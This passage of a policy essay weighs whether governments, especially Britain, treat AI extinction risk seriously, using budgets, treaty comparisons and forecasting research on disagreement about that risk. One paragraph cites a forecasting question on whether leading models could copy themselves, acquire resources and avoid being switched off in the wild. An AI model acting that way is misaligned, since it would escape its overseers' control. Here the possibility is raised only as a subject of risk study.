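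On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee includes members of both houses but cannot legislate, and it based its argument on severe risks to human rights. A bill passed on those grounds alone would not count as constraint.

| Level | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Yes, by the prime minister | Yes, through the institute's research |
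| Acknowledgement | Yes, cautiously | Partly, since official aims stress security |
| Priority | Partly, through the summit | No, judging by the missing bill |
| Resources | Yes, £100 million to start | Yes, about £66 million a year |
| Constraint | No | No, despite the promise |

Counting each "yes" as one and each "partly" as a half gives Britain 3.5 in 2023 and 2.5 in 2026. These totals are misleading because some levels matter more than others. Britain's statements weakened, but its institute survived a change of government, and regular funding for specialists probably does more than a prime minister's speech. The missing bill is a more serious failing because the government promised it.

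The British institute's budget is about £50 of every million pounds of British public spending, whereas the American institute's 2024 funding was roughly $1.50 of every million dollars in the federal budget. The true gap is wider, because the British total includes local government spending and the American one does not. But much of the British institute's work concerns cyberattacks and other misuse. If a tenth of its budget went on loss of control, that would be £5 of every million pounds of public spending.

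### Nuclear, pandemic and climate risk

The extinction statement said that AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By treaties and money, it plainly does not.

| Risk | Main agreements | Indication of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, with inspections | Over €400 million a year for the UN's nuclear agency |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, without inspections; World Health Organization pandemic agreement, adopted in 2025 | Pandemic preparedness has its own international funds |
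| Climate change | UN convention of 1992; Paris Agreement of 2015 | About $1.9 trillion of public and private finance in 2023, according to the Climate Policy Initiative |
| AI | Council of Europe convention, opened for signature in 2024, on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | About £66 million a year for Britain's institute |

The spending figures in the table cover very different things. Much of the climate finance goes to power stations, electricity grids and cars, which people would need anyway. The AI figure leaves out what companies spend on controlling their own models, which doesn't appear in any public budget.

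The comparison also favours the older risks because governments have had longer to respond to them. AI has been on the agenda of summits only since 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after Hiroshima. An American proposal for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, and there was still no nuclear treaty three years after the bombing. Governments adopted the pandemic agreement only after Covid-19 had killed millions of people.

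Even a fair comparison of total spending would not prove neglect, because neglect depends on what extra money would achieve. Suppose, hypothetically, that £100 million would cut the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 1% to 0.9%, or the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.95%. The AI catastrophe is ten times as likely, but the money reduces risk by twice as much when spent on pandemics. Extra money could also do more good on AI than on a better-funded problem such as climate change, since the first AI testing institute may achieve more than the thousandth wind farm.

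The gap can show that a government is being inconsistent. If it says AI is as dangerous as nuclear war but spends almost nothing on the risk, it owes the public an explanation. Spending that little would be consistent if the government thought the risk was tiny.

### Whether low attention could be correct

All these comparisons depend on how large the risk is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate good enough for governments to act on. They object to treating guesses as measurements, especially when governments want to use them to justify restricting people, but they don't claim that the risk is zero.

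An insurer can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers, but a forecaster of human extinction from AI has no comparable cases. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone would lose control of a superintelligent machine.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. The unknowns for AI are future technology and how people will govern it, and no comparable theory covers them.

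That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting other events, was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record would show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate forecaster was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

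That number is so large because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 would be enough. A quicker check can detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events. If someone gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none happens, the chance of that result under their own forecasts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But people can't find 500 settled questions that resemble human extinction from AI, so the lack of comparable cases is the stronger objection.

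Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of existential risk from AI are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They therefore advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. On this view, a government that tests models for their usefulness to hackers but doesn't restrict training may be responding about as it should, and restricting development would be a mistake.

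Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus and had worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful for policy even when an event is unlike any other. She pointed out that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also make changes visible. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But wars have many precedents, so this success does little to answer the main objection.

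Numbers can also expose contradictions that words like "very unlikely" would hide, as one of Hickman's examples shows, apparently by accident. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI cyberattack, and would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a chance of extinction of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

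In what seems the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two cannot be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A cautious government would want policies that work reasonably well whether the risk is negligible or high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in advance by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, but that principle of government doesn't help estimate how dangerous AI is.

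Narayanan and Kapoor's objection hardly applies to forecasts of what institutions will do. Parliaments pass or reject bills every year, so forecasters have plenty of comparable cases to draw on, and the outcome is known within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects can help policymakers if the questions are clear enough.

### How much policy would change people's minds

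Estimates of the risk include a guess about how institutions will respond. People who expect governments to prevent a disaster will give it a lower probability, which someone could misread as a reason for governments to do nothing. It would help to know how much of the disagreement about the risk comes from disagreement about policy.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, in April and May 2023. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. Participants read background material, argued online, and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's opinions.

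The worried group and the sceptics barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which AI permanently ruled a large human population would not have counted.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about the risk if the event happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant would have to believe about the risk if the event did not happen. The table gives the medians for some of the policy questions.

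| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried) | Chance (sceptics) | Worried group's risk if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser | 65% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| AI regulation | 36% | 50% | 18% | 28% |
| Intergovernmental AI safety body including the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22% |
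| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |

The sceptics' median stayed between 0.09% and 0.14% for every outcome in these rows. Required testing would not have changed the median person's forecast in either group, although the groups disagreed greatly about whether testing would be required. A testing law is an important measure of how governments respond, but these participants found it useless as evidence about who is right about the risk.

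The pause would have changed the worried group's estimates most, but they thought it very unlikely. For a person who held that group's median opinions, the estimate would start at about 21%. It would have a 5% chance of falling by 12 points and a 95% chance of rising by less than one, for an average change of about 1.2 points in either direction.

The question that did most to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. This question was about AI's abilities, not policy. In the typical pairing, a worried participant and a sceptic were 22.7 percentage points apart. They expected to be about 30 points apart if the answer was yes and 19 if it was no. Weighting those two gaps by how likely they thought each answer was gives an expected gap only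 about 5% smaller than the original.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a strict law can reduce the risk, but can also be a sign that AI has become alarming enough for politicians to pass one. These effects can cancel out, so policy may make a difference to the danger even if a new law doesn't change the overall estimate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the shift in public awareness seemed to make a slowdown more likely.

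The study was small, and participants answered most of these questions in about ten minutes. Nobody gave a forecast for several events happening together. A testing law, an international body and a pause might persuade people in combination even if none of them would alone.

The worried participants in this study were much more confident than the sceptics that the United States would require testing and adopt the policies Muehlhauser had suggested, although worried people are often pessimistic about governments, as Muehlhauser was in 2013. By December 2026 Congress had passed no testing law. The question runs until 2030, but the worried participants' 80% already looks high compared with the 45% that Metaculus forecasters gave to mandatory evaluations for catastrophic risk before 2035.

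In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that people worried about AI risk rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history. Another accepted this but thought the arguments' failure to persuade forecasters with good records was a strong sign that they were not good enough. Neither point depends on what governments do before 2030, which fits the finding that policy explains little of the disagreement.

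### Questions that would measure seriousness better

Good questions would cover both the cost of a measure and the reason for it, with the same wording for each government. The following set could apply to the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and the EU. In these questions, "the risk" means human extinction from AI or a permanent loss of human control.

1. **Acknowledgement.** By 31 December 2028, will the government publish a document stating in its own name that AI could lead to the risk? Quoting scientists does not count, and neither does "loss of control" unless the document says it could be permanent.
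2. **Priority.** Will the government's main annual programme for 2028, such as the King's Speech or its nearest equivalent, include a measure that official documents tie to the risk?
3. **Resources.** What share of central government spending in 2028 will go to work on the risk? The lower figure counts only sums that published accounts list separately. The upper figure counts the whole budget of every institute that does some of this work.
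4. **Constraint.** On 31 December 2028, will a regulator have a legal power, created because of the risk, to stop the training or release of a model? If so, has it used that power?
5. **Company sacrifice.** By the same date, will a developer based there delay a training run or release by at least 90 days because of the risk, having given an outside auditor its original schedule beforehand?
6. **Durability.** If a measure earns a "yes" to question 4, will it still be in force a year after the next change of political leadership?

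Two people should answer each question separately from the same documents, as coders do in political science, and a third should settle any disagreement. They might disagree about Britain's record. Sunak said in his speech that humanity could lose control of AI completely but not that the loss would be permanent, so the speech should fail the first question. The Government Office for Science's paper is harder to judge, because it only left open the possibility of an existential threat.

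Britain's answer on constraint, based on its record up to September 2026, would be a clear "no". Its figure for resources would be between zero, if the institute's accounts do not list work on loss of control separately, and about £50 per million pounds of public spending. The government could narrow that range by adding a line to the accounts for spending on that work.
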